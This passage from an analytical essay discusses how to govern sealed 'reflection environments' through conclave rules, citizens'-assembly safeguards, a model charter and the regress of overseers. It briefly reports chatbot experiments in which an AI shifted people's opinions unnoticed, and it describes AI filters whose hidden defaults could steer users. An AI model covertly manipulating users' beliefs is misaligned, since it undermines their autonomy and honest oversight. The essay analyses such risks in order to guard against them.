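- The group is small, and its members are alike enough to understand one another easily.
- Everyone communicates constantly, which usually limits the group to about five people, or up to 15 in overlapping subgroups.
- More than one person can do each job, so nobody is indispensable.

A reflection environment would fail the first condition, and any environment meant to include a range of opinion would fail the second. But much of the purpose of a reflection environment is to get people talking about what matters to them, which Freeman thought informal groups did well. Participants could therefore talk in small groups without leaders, while keeping formal rules for admitting people, choosing speakers and reporting results.

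For those jobs, Freeman recommends that the group choose people for specific tasks and make them answer to it. It should spread the tasks widely, rotate them, match them to people's abilities, and give everyone the same information and resources. She warns that rotating too quickly leaves people no time to learn a job. This is a serious problem if there are also permanent staff, because a newcomer is in no position to tell them they are wrong.

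### How the papal conclave governs itself

The papal conclave is a long-running example of a sealed body that mostly runs itself. Cardinals shut themselves in the Vatican to elect a pope, and they do their own chairing, voting and counting. The conclave can show how a sealed group controls its own affairs, but very little about how months of isolation affect people's values, since the cardinals are filling a post and the 2025 conclave lasted two days.

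The Holy See's *Universi Dominici Gregis* (1996), as Pope Benedict XVI revised it in 2013, divides the administrator's powers like this:

| Power | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Entry | Earlier popes, who named the cardinals. Those who turned 80 before the vacancy cannot vote, but the electors cannot otherwise exclude a colleague. |
| Staff | The camerlengo (the cardinal who looks after the Vatican's affairs between popes) and three assistants, who must approve everyone. The assistants are electors drawn by lot, one from each of the three ranks of cardinal, and replaced every three days. |
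| Communications | The same four cardinals, who can allow outside contact only in urgent cases. Newspapers, radio and television are forbidden. |
| Speakers | The cardinals, who choose two clerics to address them. |
| Counting | Nine electors drawn by lot. Three count the votes, three collect votes from the sick and three check the count. |
| Procedure | The pope who issued the rules. The cardinals can settle doubts about their meaning by majority vote, but cannot change the election procedure even if they all agree. |

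Drawing lots makes it hard for a minority to take over the staff. A faction that made up a third of each rank would fill all three assistant positions in about one draw in 27, and would hold them for only three days.

The fixed procedure also leaves the chair little to decide. The dean of the cardinals was too old to vote in the 2025 conclave, so Cardinal Pietro Parolin presided, according to Angelus News' *Cardinal Tagle elected dean of College of Cardinals*. Parolin was one of the two leading candidates, and he lost. A chair who could choose the order of the votes or decide when to stop might have done better.

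The drawback of the fixed rules is that the electors cannot repair a bad one. The original 1996 text let them drop the two-thirds requirement after a long deadlock, so a bare majority could wait and then elect its own candidate. Only a pope could correct this, and Benedict restored the two-thirds rule in 2007.

### Who chose the electors?

Earlier popes had appointed every elector, so they controlled admission before any of the safeguards in the table applied. *Conclave voters urged to elect a pope who seeks unity*, a news report from the day the 2025 conclave opened, says Pope Francis had named 108 of the 133 electors. A candidate needed 89 votes, so Francis's appointees could have elected a pope on their own. The other 25 electors were 20 short of the number needed to block one. Drawing lots for the nine vote-counting places offers little protection here, because a group of 108 would fill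 about seven of them on average.

Francis had also named more electors than the legal limit of 120. The cardinals announced in the Holy See Press Office's *Declaration of the Congregation of Cardinals* (2025) that by naming so many he had dispensed with the limit, so the extra cardinals could vote. This reading was reasonable, since a pope can waive Church law of this kind. But the body deciding who could vote included the cardinals whose votes were in question, and it had no outside court to ask.

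A pope who chose the electors could not choose his successor's opinions. Francis's appointees divided their votes among several candidates. Cardinals named by John Paul II and Benedict XVI elected Francis in 2013, and he took the Church in a noticeably different direction from either. Still, a pope who names most of the electors can make some outcomes very unlikely, and the founders of a self-governing reflection environment would have the same power in choosing its first members.

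### How an emperor reached inside

Catholic monarchs used to claim a right to veto candidates for pope. *Relacja kard. Jana Puzyny o konklawe 1903 r* (Urban, 2002) discusses the last use of this right, when Cardinal Jan Puzyna of Kraków announced a veto against the leading candidate, Cardinal Mariano Rampolla, on behalf of Emperor Franz Joseph of Austria-Hungary. A participant carried the veto in, so the emperor did not have to get a message past the walls during the conclave.

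According to the encyclopedia article *Papal veto*, the conclave rejected the veto, but Rampolla lost support over the next few ballots and Giuseppe Sarto won. The veto may not have caused this, since Rampolla might have failed to reach two-thirds anyway. In January 1904 Sarto, by then Pope Pius X, abolished the practice, though this last veto may have helped him win. He banned cardinals from passing on a veto, on pain of excommunication. The current rules keep the ban, extend it to staff, and cover even a veto presented as a simple wish.

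The organisers of the 2025 conclave put much of their effort into blocking electronic communication. The Journal's *The extreme measures taken to ensure the secrecy of the conclave* (2025) describes how officials put the cardinals' phones, tablets and laptops in sealed bags, inspected their rooms and sealed the windows. Around 70 to 80 support staff swore an oath of secrecy and stayed in the Vatican without contact with their families. The Vatican switched off its mobile phone transmitters, and Italian media reported signal jammers around the Sistine Chapel.

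Even so, one cardinal took a phone into the conclave. *Cardinal found with phone during secret conclave to elect Pope Leo* (McElwee, 2026) reports this from a book by Vatican correspondents Gerard O'Connell and Elisabetta Piqué. Security officials detected an active mobile connection as the cardinals prepared for their first vote. An older cardinal then found the phone in his pocket and handed it over, apparently very upset. The book doesn't suggest that he meant to use it.

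The officials could find the phone because it gave off a signal, but a promise to an emperor or an AI company can't be detected that way. A reflection environment could therefore search its participants at the door and still admit someone who had agreed to argue for a sponsor.

Secrecy was weaker after the cardinals went home. The same book gives details of the votes from interviews with participants, although the rules forbid them to talk without the pope's permission. The leaks are useful to outsiders because the cardinals burn the ballots and their notes, and the written tally goes into an archive that only a pope can open. This secrecy protects electors from pressure, but it also means outsiders could not check the result if the participants had all agreed to something improper.

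### Communities that seal themselves

Cardinals go home after a few days, but a religious or political community could keep its barrier up for generations. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers this possibility in a 2025 essay. He sets aside more familiar dangers by assuming that AI systems do what people want, power stays spread out, and nobody needs a job to live. He also assumes that governments neither force every AI to show its users a range of views nor give people complete freedom to seal themselves off.

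Shlegeris expects AI to make the outside world more frightening and isolation much easier. Manipulating an ordinary person would become easy enough to be worthwhile, so parents who feared outside influence would often be right. At present, isolation takes constant work and deprives children of qualifications and contacts. But AI could write thousands of gripping novels that share a community's values, teach advanced calculus without ever mentioning evolution, and read every message a child receives. If people also stopped dying of old age, the elders who made the rules might never give way to a younger generation.

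In his main example, a pastor asks an AI what more contact with AI will do to his congregation. It replies that people who use AI to defend their faith will grow more faithful and the others will lose theirs. The pastor asks for advice, and the AI proposes content filters, monitoring, and lessons that prepare young people to resist doubt. Some of the congregation follow the plan and keep their faith for a very long time.

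Many people Shlegeris knows are more optimistic. They think anyone who reflected properly would want beliefs that respond to reason and evidence. Given enough time, creationists would notice that rocks are too old to fit their beliefs. Most people would end up somewhere near secular liberalism, or would at least be willing to change their minds.

Shlegeris thinks his friends wrongly assume that most people love argument as much as they do. He expects that most people would keep a belief central to their identity if it conflicted with the principle of believing what they would believe if they were wiser. A devout Christian whose AI concluded that Christianity was unfounded would stop using that AI, perhaps switching to an equally capable one that disagreed. Competition between AI suppliers would then help people avoid challenges to their beliefs.

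He presents no data on how many people would behave this way and says he isn't confident that events will go as he describes. A believer could object that secular people also protect their deepest commitments. Few parents would let an AI argue their child into cruelty, however clever its arguments, so refusing to listen is not always a mistake.

The pastor's position is a problem even if his faith is true. He looks like a participant because he belongs to the community and shares its beliefs, but he decides what everyone else will hear. The AI gives him a plan whose goal is keeping the faith. The same AI could have helped if he had asked how members could find out whether they would still believe after hearing the best objections. Adults can at least reject the plan, but children grow up under it without ever having agreed to it.

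### One person and an AI guard

The smallest environment has one participant, protected by a personal AI assistant that screens her messages, her news and the strangers who want to talk to her. She chooses the assistant, tells it what to block, can ask it for the best case against her views, and can switch it off. No clique can form, and no majority can outvote her.

She can still be steered by her own earlier choices. Suppose in January she is tired of campaigners and tells the assistant to block anything meant to make her feel guilty about what she eats. By December she has heard almost nothing about farm animals. When the assistant asks whether to keep the setting, she sees no reason to change it. A different setting in January might have made her a vegetarian by December. In January, then, she acts as the administrator, with real power over who she becomes.

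She may have wanted that, since people often make rules in calm moments to protect themselves in difficult ones. But the setting controls the evidence she will use to judge it. Asking her to renew it every month would not help much unless she first saw some of what it had blocked.

The assistant's defaults also influence her, because she cannot give instructions for every case. The company that built the assistant decides what counts as manipulation unless she says otherwise, and can add instructions she never sees. Even an honest and accurate assistant could mislead her. Suppose it blocks 95% of manipulative messages and 5% of honest ones, and she receives 10,000 messages a year.

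| | 1% of messages are manipulative | 50% are manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative messages blocked | 95 | 4,750 |
| Honest messages blocked | 495 | 250 |
| Share of blocked messages that were honest | 84% | 5% |

In the first case, the assistant could truthfully tell her that it had stopped 590 suspicious messages, and she might feel grateful, although most of them were harmless. In the second case, the guard is well worth having. At least 95% of what reaches her is honest in both cases, so she can tell little from her inbox about how dangerous the outside world is. The wrongly blocked messages might also be the ones she most needs, if the guard tends to mistake upsetting arguments for manipulative ones.

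A friend could tell which case applies by reading 20 random blocked messages. About 17 would be honest in the first case and one in the second. The friend would need to read the actual messages, because the assistant would summarize them using the same judgement it used to block them.

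## Which rules limit what an administrator can do?

The friend who reads a sample of blocked messages can catch a biased AI guard because she picks the messages herself and the guard cannot edit them. A larger environment needs checks like this written into its charter. Nobody has tried such rules in a sealed environment, but citizens' assemblies have tried most of them, usually over a few weekends. We have learned more from them about how each rule fails than about how much steering it prevents.

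### Dividing the job

An administrator who chooses the questions, speakers and facilitators can push participants in one direction through several small choices. This is harder when separate bodies hold these powers, because the people who choose the speakers cannot also write the questions or lead the discussion afterwards.

In Scotland's national assembly on climate change, which met online during the COVID-19 pandemic, a secretariat made up mostly of seconded civil servants ran the process, a stewarding group agreed the question, and an Evidence Group worked on what members would hear. There were also two conveners. Some organisers interviewed for the Scottish Government's research report *Scotland's Climate Assembly* were unsure who made the final decisions. One said that staff often had to create things for the conveners to say and do, and that the conveners "had no authority in the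 process." The Scottish Government had published arrangements that made the assembly independent of ministers, but one organiser thought the secretariat was part of the government.

When nobody knows who decides, whoever is at work every day will usually decide, as happened in Ostbelgien. Unequal hours can have a similar effect. One Scottish organiser thought the Evidence Group was fairly balanced on paper but less so in practice, because some members had more time. A charter should therefore name one final decision-maker for each power and require that the members of each body be paid for the same number of hours.

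Dividing the job can also give critics a role, but they may not stay. Members of Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group, joined the stewarding group but left before the assembly began, partly because they thought the organisers were limiting discussion to existing law and policy. A few organisers said these members had a lot of influence early on, but they were not there to object to later decisions.

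Guidance differs on whether the commissioner should help run the process. DemocracyNext's *The Governance of a Citizens' Assembly*, a template for organisers, puts the commissioner's representatives on the team in charge of the whole process. Chwalisz's *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making*, written for the OECD, gives the final say to a team at arm's length from the commissioner. Involving officials may make them more willing to act on the results, but that matters less when people are trying to work out what they value.

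### Rotation and term limits

People who stay in a post for a long time gain influence, and outsiders have longer to win them over. Chwalisz, in *Reimagining democratic institutions*, argues that permanent citizens' bodies are more likely to become politicised if members serve long terms, and that regular rotation reduces this risk. Toronto's planning panel, for example, replaced its members by lot every two years. The argument is reasonable, but she doesn't measure how much rotation helps.

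Suppose anyone who takes a post has a 5% chance of being corrupt. If one person holds it all year, there is a 5% chance that a corrupt person has twelve months to do harm. If six people hold it for two months each, the chance that at least one is corrupt rises to about 26%, though each has only two months to do harm. Rotation therefore suits posts where influence builds up slowly, such as leading a discussion group. It is a bad idea where a single act can do the damage, such as leaking participants' home addresses.

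Rotating participants can also leave power with permanent staff, as in Ostbelgien, so term limits should apply to the staff too.

### Yukon's oversight committee

In 2024 Yukon, a Canadian territory of about 45,000 people, asked 38 residents whether it should change how it elects its legislature. The chair, Sara McPhee-Knowles, had most of an administrator's powers. Under the Yukon Legislative Assembly's *Duties of the Chair of the Yukon Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform* (2024), she selected the staff, drafted rules of procedure for members to adopt, and was responsible for the final report. Nobody could appeal her rulings on procedure. McPhee-Knowles (2025) explains in *Applying Seven Principles for Citizens' Assemblies to the Yukon Citizens' Assembly* that she also chose the speakers.

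She set up a committee of three volunteers to advise and oversee her: a retired senior civil servant, the director of a local youth organisation, and Marjan Ehsassi, who runs FIDE - North America, a group that promotes citizens' assemblies. She described its work in an interview with Herz, in *The Importance of a Chair and an Insight Committee*. The committee met three times by video call. It saw the agenda and list of speakers and could comment on them, but the chair did not need its approval. Members could send complaints to an address that reached all three volunteers directly. The two local volunteers also counted the secret ballots, so neither the chair nor her staff handled them.

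Counting the ballots was the committee's most useful power, because it made one way of falsifying the result impossible. The committee's influence over the speakers depended on whether the chair was willing to listen. As far as she knows, nobody complained, which could mean that nothing went wrong. But the local volunteers never came to watch, and she thinks some members might have found it easier to raise concerns with people they had met.

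The committee was also less separate from the organisers than it looked. FIDE - North America describes its role as giving technical guidance on the assembly's design and proceedings, so Ehsassi was overseeing a process that her own organisation had helped to shape. FIDE - North America's board includes Peter MacLeod, who advised the chair for a fee and whose company trained the facilitators. None of this suggests that anyone behaved badly. McPhee-Knowles calls the committee crucial, but she created it and FIDE published the interview, so an outside evaluation would be better evidence.

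A reflection environment could keep the complaints address and the independent count. Someone other than the administrator should appoint the committee, and its members should have to visit.

### Published records and minority reports

Published records make it riskier for an administrator to leave out an expert, slant a briefing paper or misreport a discussion. The OECD principles call for organisers to publish agendas, briefing papers, recordings of the people giving evidence and the method of selecting participants. An administrator could comply with this and still hide the most important choices, because these records do not show who was turned down. The record should also include rejected questions and experts, with the reasons for rejecting them.

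Recording every conversation may just move the real discussion elsewhere. Leirset (2021) compared two municipalities in Norway, where political meetings are mostly open, with two in Denmark, where closed meetings are more common. Politicians deliberated better in closed meetings, and compulsory openness pushed deliberation into informal meetings. Participants in a reflection environment have no voters to impress, so the effect may be weaker. But they may well hesitate to admit a doubt about their religion if they know their families will read the record.

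Minority reports guard against an administrator or majority presenting a divided group as united. Involve's *Collective decision making* includes them, where relevant, in a standard for British assemblies. In Yukon, assembly members drafted their own part of the final report, and a self-selected group led the writing of a minority report. In Ireland, by contrast, the secretariat writes the first draft of the Citizens' Assembly's report.

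Later accounts of a result can still leave out the dissent. Although the Yukon Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform had a minority report, members told the premier in *Support for Implementing Ranked Balloting in Elections* (2026) that they had recommended ranked ballots "by consensus." They may have meant only that most people broadly agreed. A charter could require every official summary to give the vote count and link to the dissent. But a minority report can't help if the administrator has persuaded everyone, because nobody will write one.

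### The right to leave

Participants who have the right to leave do not have to put up with bullying, and if many leave at once, outsiders can see that something is wrong. But participants must also be able to afford to leave. Yukon paid its members 200 Canadian dollars a day. At that rate a full year would pay $73,000, and someone who had given up a job to take part could hardly risk losing that income halfway through. Continuing to pay people for a couple of months after they leave would help. They should also be free to describe what happened.

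Leaving protects the person who goes, but if mostly critics leave, opinion among those who stay shifts towards the administrator. An inspector should therefore interview everyone who leaves. The final report should also compare the initial views of those who left with the initial views of those who stayed.

### Conclusions that stay provisional

If an administrator steers the conclusion despite these rules, the effects matter less when people can reverse it. Before Yukon's assembly met, a committee of legislators had recommended that the public vote on any new voting system before its introduction and after a trial period, according to Elections Yukon's *Plebiscite*. This is a good model for value judgements too, since people often learn what a principle means by living under it.

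The same openness lets a commissioner ignore conclusions it dislikes. In November 2025, 56.1% of Yukon voters backed ranked voting in a non-binding vote, but the incoming premier, Currie Dixon, called ranked voting wrong and the exercise a waste of money, as *Yukon voters follow citizens' assembly* (2025) reports. The Yukon Legislative Assembly's *Final Report of the Special Committee on the Yukon Citizens' Assembly* (2023) names Dixon as one of the three members of the committee that drew up the assembly's terms of reference.

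An administrator could also abuse a right to reopen questions by reopening them until it got the answer it wanted. To prevent this, the charter should fix the review date in advance and give the review to new participants under a different administrator. A second review also rejects some good principles. If a group endorses a bad principle 20% of the time and a good one 80% of the time, requiring a second, independent group to agree cuts the bad endorsements to 4% and the good ones to 64%. The extra caution is worthwhile when the conclusion would be hard to undo.

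### Inspection against insulation

Most of these safeguards depend on outsiders finding out what happens inside. But every channel that lets outsiders inspect the environment also lets them influence it. For example, a journalist who interviews a participant can suggest an answer. Even when a channel carries information only outwards, a persuader can use that information to work out whom to approach and which arguments might work.

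The OECD principles call for publication, but they also call for small-group discussions to be private and for organisers to name participants only after the process ends, and only with their consent. Yukon's organisers kept members' names secret because they feared lobbying in such a small place, and some people criticised them for it. Their fear was reasonable, since an interest group sent out a misleading leaflet that made some residents think the assembly had already decided.

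There are three main ways to inspect an environment while limiting influence over it.

**Delayed publication** keeps the records closed until the environment ends. This stops outsiders from using them to influence the discussion, but also from using them to help participants. If an administrator starts steering the discussion in month two of a twelve-month environment, the steering could continue for ten months before outsiders see the records. The delay also gives the administrator time to edit them. To make edits detectable, an archivist could publish a short code each day, calculated from that day's record. Changing even one word later would produce a different code. Readers still could not tell whether a conversation had been left out from the start.

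**One-way observation**, such as a live video feed, lets outsiders catch problems early. It also gives an AI company or a political party a daily account of who is wavering and why, which it could act on through a participant's relatives or a member of staff. Participants would also know they had an audience, which is the same problem Leirset found with open meetings.

**Inspectors who may report to an outside body but may not speak to participants** would see everything, including private discussions, and report any breach. Few people would then have the information, and they would have no authorised way to argue with participants. But because they would be in the room, they could still signal approval or disapproval by nodding or shaking their heads, as the moderators at Yale could.

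A Finnish experiment gives some reason to think that outsiders can be present without disrupting discussion. *Can politicians and citizens deliberate together?* describes a mini-public in which two local politicians joined half of the discussion groups. The researchers found no difference between those groups and the others. A silent inspector should be less disruptive than a politician who takes part in the discussion. But the experiment may have missed a modest effect, and it could not show what happens when the same inspectors come back every week for a year.

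The best arrangement is probably to have a few outside inspectors watch the process and to publish everything afterwards. The inspectors need some way to stop serious misconduct, but this also gives outsiders a way to influence participants. If the inspectors can order only a short pause, and participants aren't told why until the process ends, there is little room for persuasion. Someone could still benefit from a pause just before a vote they oppose, so the vote should go ahead automatically once the pause is over.

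### A test with two administrators

Inspectors can check whether an administrator followed the rules, but not whether a different administrator would have got a different answer. An experiment can test this. Grönlund and Herne (2022) explain in *Experimental Methods* that experiments let researchers identify causes by controlling conditions that vary together in ordinary life.

Suppose a commissioner randomly assigns 200 people to each of two administrators. One administrator favours a principle and the other opposes it. At the end, 58% of the first administrator's participants endorse the principle, compared with 42% of the second's. The estimated steering power is the difference between these shares, 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16, or 16 percentage points.

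To judge whether chance could have produced this gap, we need its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary if the administrators made no difference. Half of all 400 participants endorsed the principle, so if every answer were independent, the standard error would be:

√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.05, or 5 points

The gap is 3.2 times that. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 700 trials, so the gap looks like strong evidence of steering.

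But these people deliberated in groups of ten and, as in the Yale experiment, members of a group influence one another, so their answers are not independent. Suppose the correlation between the answers of people in the same group is 0.2. The usual correction multiplies the standard error by the square root of 1 + (group size − 1) × correlation:

5 × √(1 + 9 × 0.2) = 5 × √2.8 = 8.4 points

The gap is now only 1.9 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. The true effect is plausibly between roughly zero and 32 points.

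The larger figure is correct because the 200 people under each administrator provide less information than 200 people answering independently. If the correlation were 1, everyone in a group would always agree, and the 200 people would give only 20 separate answers. At 0.2, they provide about as much information as 71 independent people. Anyone who uses the 5-point figure will too often accuse an administrator of steering when a few lively groups caused the gap.

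To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 16-point effect, the commissioner would need about 43 groups of ten under each administrator, or 860 people in total. The groups must also stay apart. If everyone under one administrator eats together and hears the same speeches, they may behave like one large group, and adding people will not help much.

Even a large, careful test would miss several kinds of steering:

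- Both administrators might push the same way.
- Someone might have steered the result before the random assignment, by choosing the question or deciding who could volunteer.
- The administrators might behave well because they know about the test.
- The effect might appear only after participants go home.

A gap would not prove misconduct either, since one administrator might be more skilled, for example at getting quiet people to speak. With only two administrators, the test cannot separate the effect of their preferences from the effect of their skill. Separating the two effects would take many administrators on each side and inspectors who could describe what each one did.

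### What practitioners and scholars say about standards

People who run mini-publics mostly rely on experience and reputation. In *Holding this space*, Parry (2024) analysed interviews with 25 practitioners who design and run mini-publics and found that only a minority had formal procedures for dealing with ethical problems.

Several practitioners had faced attempts by commissioners to steer the process. Commissioners argued over the choice of experts and tried to change final reports that participants had written, and one threatened to withhold payment until it got its way. One practitioner, whom Parry calls Maggie, ran a six-day jury for an authority that feared the jury would answer no. The authority told her to deliver a maybe, and she refused. Practitioners also treated it as a warning sign when a commissioner wanted people to sign non-disclosure agreements. A few had threatened to pull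 out of a project, but only one had left a contract.

Parry concludes that practitioners can and do resist commissioners. The interviews are better evidence that practitioners can resist than that they usually do, since people who gave in have less reason to volunteer the story. The researchers found interviewees through their own contacts and then those people's contacts, and nobody in the sample worked under an authoritarian government. Experienced practitioners have more power to refuse than new firms that need the money. A charter could give everyone some of that power by requiring the commissioner to pay in advance.

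Some practitioners think participants are the best protection for the process, because they quickly recognise and report attempts to steer them. This seems to conflict with the chatbot experiments, in which you could not tell from people's opinions of the AI that it had influenced them. Both could be right, because a group will notice an official who tries to rewrite its report but may miss a slight emphasis in every answer an assistant gives.

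Practitioners have no agreed set of standards to follow. Parry, Curato and Dryzek (2025), in *How should deliberative mini-publics be governed?*, found five shared viewpoints among practitioners, researchers, advocates and policymakers. They used Q methodology, which looks for shared viewpoints in how people respond to a set of statements.

| View | What protects a mini-public's integrity |
|---|---|
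| Rule-bound professionalism | Effective standards and good working relations with policymakers |
| Professional autonomy | An alliance of practitioners, academics and the public, at a greater distance from government |
| Structural constraints | Confronting inequalities of power, with participants in charge instead of professionals |
| Against uniformity | Close partnerships with government that suit each place |
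| Community context | Meeting the needs of the community |

The technique shows which views exist but not how common each one is. Parry and colleagues do not think the field has to choose one answer for everyone.

The main objection to common standards is that they may reflect the political habits of the wealthy countries where most of them originate. This is a serious worry for rules about how to argue in a reflection environment, since they could favour one moral tradition over another. It matters much less for rules about who counts the votes. Common rules also make breaches easier to spot, as happened in Ireland when a recruiter used the wrong method. So it makes sense to standardise counting, records and removal from office, and let participants adapt how they talk.

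### A model charter

The charter below is for 150 people who spend a year together in fifteen groups of ten. In the table, "tribunal" means an outside court or panel that hears complaints.

| Power | Who holds it | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting participants | A public statistics office, using a lottery with published rules | The tribunal |
| Running the environment from day to day | A director and staff on one-year contracts | Two-thirds of participants by secret ballot, or the tribunal |
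| Setting the questions | 15 participants drawn by lot for terms of up to six months, with five replaced every two months | A majority of participants |
| Choosing speakers and reading | Six people nominated by organisations that disagree with one another; any two can add a speaker | The tribunal, if 15 participants complain |
| Leading discussions | Facilitators from a separate organisation, assigned to groups at random and moved every two months | Seven members of a group can have theirs replaced |
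| Supplying AI tools | Two unrelated suppliers, which must show participants every instruction the tools receive | A majority of participants |
| Keeping records and counting votes | An archivist with no other role, with two participants drawn by lot to watch each count | The tribunal |
| Inspecting | Three people appointed by different outside bodies, who may report out but not speak in | The tribunal |
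| Writing the conclusions | 12 participants drawn by lot; any ten participants can attach a minority report | A majority of participants |

The commissioner appoints the director but cannot dismiss her. It pays the whole budget into a trust before anyone arrives, so it cannot threaten to withhold money when it dislikes how things are going.

Six further rules apply to everyone:

1. Any 15 participants can put an option or a rewording to the vote.
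2. The environment ends after twelve months, and nobody can extend it.
3. Anyone can leave at any time, keeps two months' pay, speaks to an inspector on the way out and signs no promise of silence.
4. The archivist publishes a code for each day's records and opens the records three months after the end, with names and private small-group discussions removed.
5. Conclusions lapse after five years unless a newly drawn group under a different director confirms them.
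6. Nobody can change the charter during the year.

Forty of the 150 participants would serve on the agenda panel at some point, which spreads the experience widely but gives each only a few months to learn the job. The ban on amendments could also keep people under a bad rule, as it can in a conclave, though here it would do so for no more than a year and they would have a right to leave.

An environment this size has too few groups to test its own director. If two directors split the fifteen groups between them, the standard error would be nearly 14 points, and a gap of up to about 27 points could easily be due to chance. Several environments would have to adopt the same charter and pool their results before anyone could measure how well the charter works.

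## Who checks the people who check the administrator?

The model charter lets participants or an outside tribunal remove almost everyone who holds power in the environment, but it gives nobody the power to remove the tribunal. If the tribunal's members became friends with the director, or stopped reading the inspectors' reports, the charter would provide no remedy. A council set up to oversee the tribunal would itself need oversight.

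The regress of trust is the problem that every overseer seems to need another overseer. It follows from the rule that a person with power over the environment is trustworthy only if another trustworthy person checks them. The director therefore needs a trustworthy inspector, the inspector needs a trustworthy tribunal, and so on. Because the number of people is finite, the chain must either stop at someone nobody checks, which breaks the rule, or loop back to someone already in it.

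A participant whose values have shifted may never learn that anyone steered her, so the trust people place in unchecked strangers every day seems a weak reason to reject the rule. Someone who asks a stranger for directions, for instance, soon finds out whether they were good.

### Plato and Juvenal

The two ancient passages people usually quote on this problem are about drunkenness and adultery. In Plato's *Republic* (403e), Socrates says that the guardians of his ideal city must not get drunk, and Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. But Socrates does not rely on their good character alone. He worries that guardians might turn on the citizens like sheepdogs attacking the flock, so he would test candidates from childhood with hardship, fear and pleasure. Those who passed would own almost nothing and live in houses that anyone could enter.

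Plato later took up this regress in Book XII of *Laws*. He wants examiners to audit the city's officials, says each should be "more than man", and then asks how to examine the examiners. He gives them public honours and lets any citizen prosecute one who becomes corrupt.

The question of who guards the guards comes from Juvenal's *Satire 6*, a long attack on Roman wives. Friends advise a husband to lock his wife indoors, and the speaker asks who will "ward the warders", since she will start with them. In a longer version of the passage, the guards share in her affairs and so keep quiet. According to *Ausonius' Juvenal and the Winstedt Fragment*, an Oxford undergraduate found that version in a medieval manuscript, and its authenticity is uncertain.

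Juvenal's guards fail because the woman they are watching has won them over, not because they are lazy or incompetent. A second set of guards would only give her more people to win over. Collusion is a different problem from idleness, so a remedy for idle checkers may do nothing to prevent it.

### What Hurwicz showed

Leonid Hurwicz shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for work on designing rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result. In his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), he argued that such rules do not enforce themselves. Economists often look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. But the calculation usually covers only moves that the rules allow. A director might gain nothing by changing the charter's recommended order of speakers, but still gain by pretending to lose one speaker's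 invitation.

Hurwicz calls the situation that includes the forbidden moves the "true game". Enforcement succeeds if breaking the rules is less attractive than keeping them in that game. This requires someone with both the power and a reason to punish misconduct, but not an endless chain of guardians. In his example, members of an agency took bribes and gave a share to their supervisors, who passed some of it to their own supervisors. Senior judicial officials then ran a sting operation that led to arrests. The sting helped their careers and protected them from blame, so they did not have to be unusually virtuous to run it.

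Relying on what he calls "casual empiricism", he argues only that enforcement is sometimes possible. He also mentions Prohibition, which nobody managed to enforce effectively.

The argument assumes that people can tell forbidden acts from permitted ones. That is easy with bribes, but an administrator would do much of the steering in a reflection environment through permitted acts, such as choosing which of several reasonable examples comes first. An ambitious official who wanted to expose this steering would have no broken rule to point to.

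### A trusted base

The simplest way to stop the regress is to find something that needs no check, which could be a device. Hurwicz mentions car parks with devices that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. The model charter's daily codes, which expose later edits to the records, are similar. But a device cannot judge whether a list of speakers was fair.

The base could also be a person. Hurwicz calls people "intervenors" if their ethics rule out corruption and they have enough power or standing to discourage it in others. He thinks they are rare, and that well-functioning societies try to choose their judges from among them.

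Intervenors are difficult to recognise. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates are intervenors, and a test of character passes all of them and a fifth of everyone else. After one test, 28 candidates remain and only 36% are intervenors. After three independent tests, the share is 93%. Plato attempted roughly this by testing candidates with hardship, fear and pleasure. But someone who is waiting for a bigger prize will behave well in every test, so the tests may not be independent.

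Even a real intervenor might steer participants. A judge of perfect integrity can apply a law as she understands it, but the charter does not specify what participants ought to value. If an intervenor is sure that she knows, her integrity gives her a reason to push them towards those values.

### Checkers in a circle

Hurwicz also describes three guards in a circle. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3, so there is no unwatched guard at the top. He says the circle works if being watched makes people truthful, which is a large assumption.

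Suppose instead that each guard is honest only if his own watcher is. All three could then stay honest indefinitely, but all three could also steal indefinitely, and the circle doesn't make honesty more likely. One guard who would be honest whatever happened could keep the other two honest. If that is guard 3, guard 2 has to behave, and so does guard 1. By the same reasoning, one incorrigible thief could lead the other two to steal. A circle therefore still needs a trusted person, although that person can be anywhere in it.

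Under the model charter, participants can dismiss the director, but the director's staff look after the participants. Ostbelgien shows how oversight can weaken under such an arrangement, since its citizen overseers came to rely on the secretariat they were supposed to monitor.

### Checkers with less and less power

A third approach lets the chain continue but gives each checker less power than the one below. Suppose a bad director could shift support for a conclusion by 20 percentage points. An inspector who can only pause sessions could shift it by 5, the panel that appoints the inspector by 1.25, and each further level by a quarter of the level below. Even an endless chain of bad checkers above the director could add only 6.7 points in total, with 0.4 of that coming from the levels above the panel. The charter could therefore stop at the panel and lose very little.

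But this counts only the harm that checkers do by acting. If the panel appoints the director's friend as inspector and he overlooks everything, the director keeps her full 20 points. The panel's mistake then leaves participants exposed to all 20, even though the panel's own power is worth only 1.25. Limiting checkers' powers protects participants from checkers who meddle but not from those who do nothing, and a checker with too little power may be unable to stop anything.

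### The public as the last check

Hurwicz seems to prefer elections as a solution. If corrupt police have corrupt supervisors who hold elected office, voters can remove those supervisors. The chain of oversight then ends with the people the officials guard, who have their own reasons to care. He assumes that voters can vote freely and are angry enough to act.

Voters notice police corruption because they are its victims. Steering inside a reflection environment would affect a few hundred people who might not feel harmed, so the public would have to learn about it from published records. People also want insulation because they fear that machine persuasion will distort public opinion. If it does, the public is a poor final judge of what participants conclude. The public can judge well enough if that fear is mistaken, but then there is much less need for the environment.

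The public could still answer narrower questions, such as whether the published vote count matches the ballots. Persuasive AI might confuse people about that too, but anyone who doubted the count could repeat it.

### Planting violations to test the checker

In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, the economist David Rahman (2012) offers a remedy for checkers who don't check. In an earlier working paper, Rahman (2010) imagines Ann, a restaurant owner who pays Bob to check each night that the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him extra for reporting a mismatch, he will report one every night without looking. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to look.

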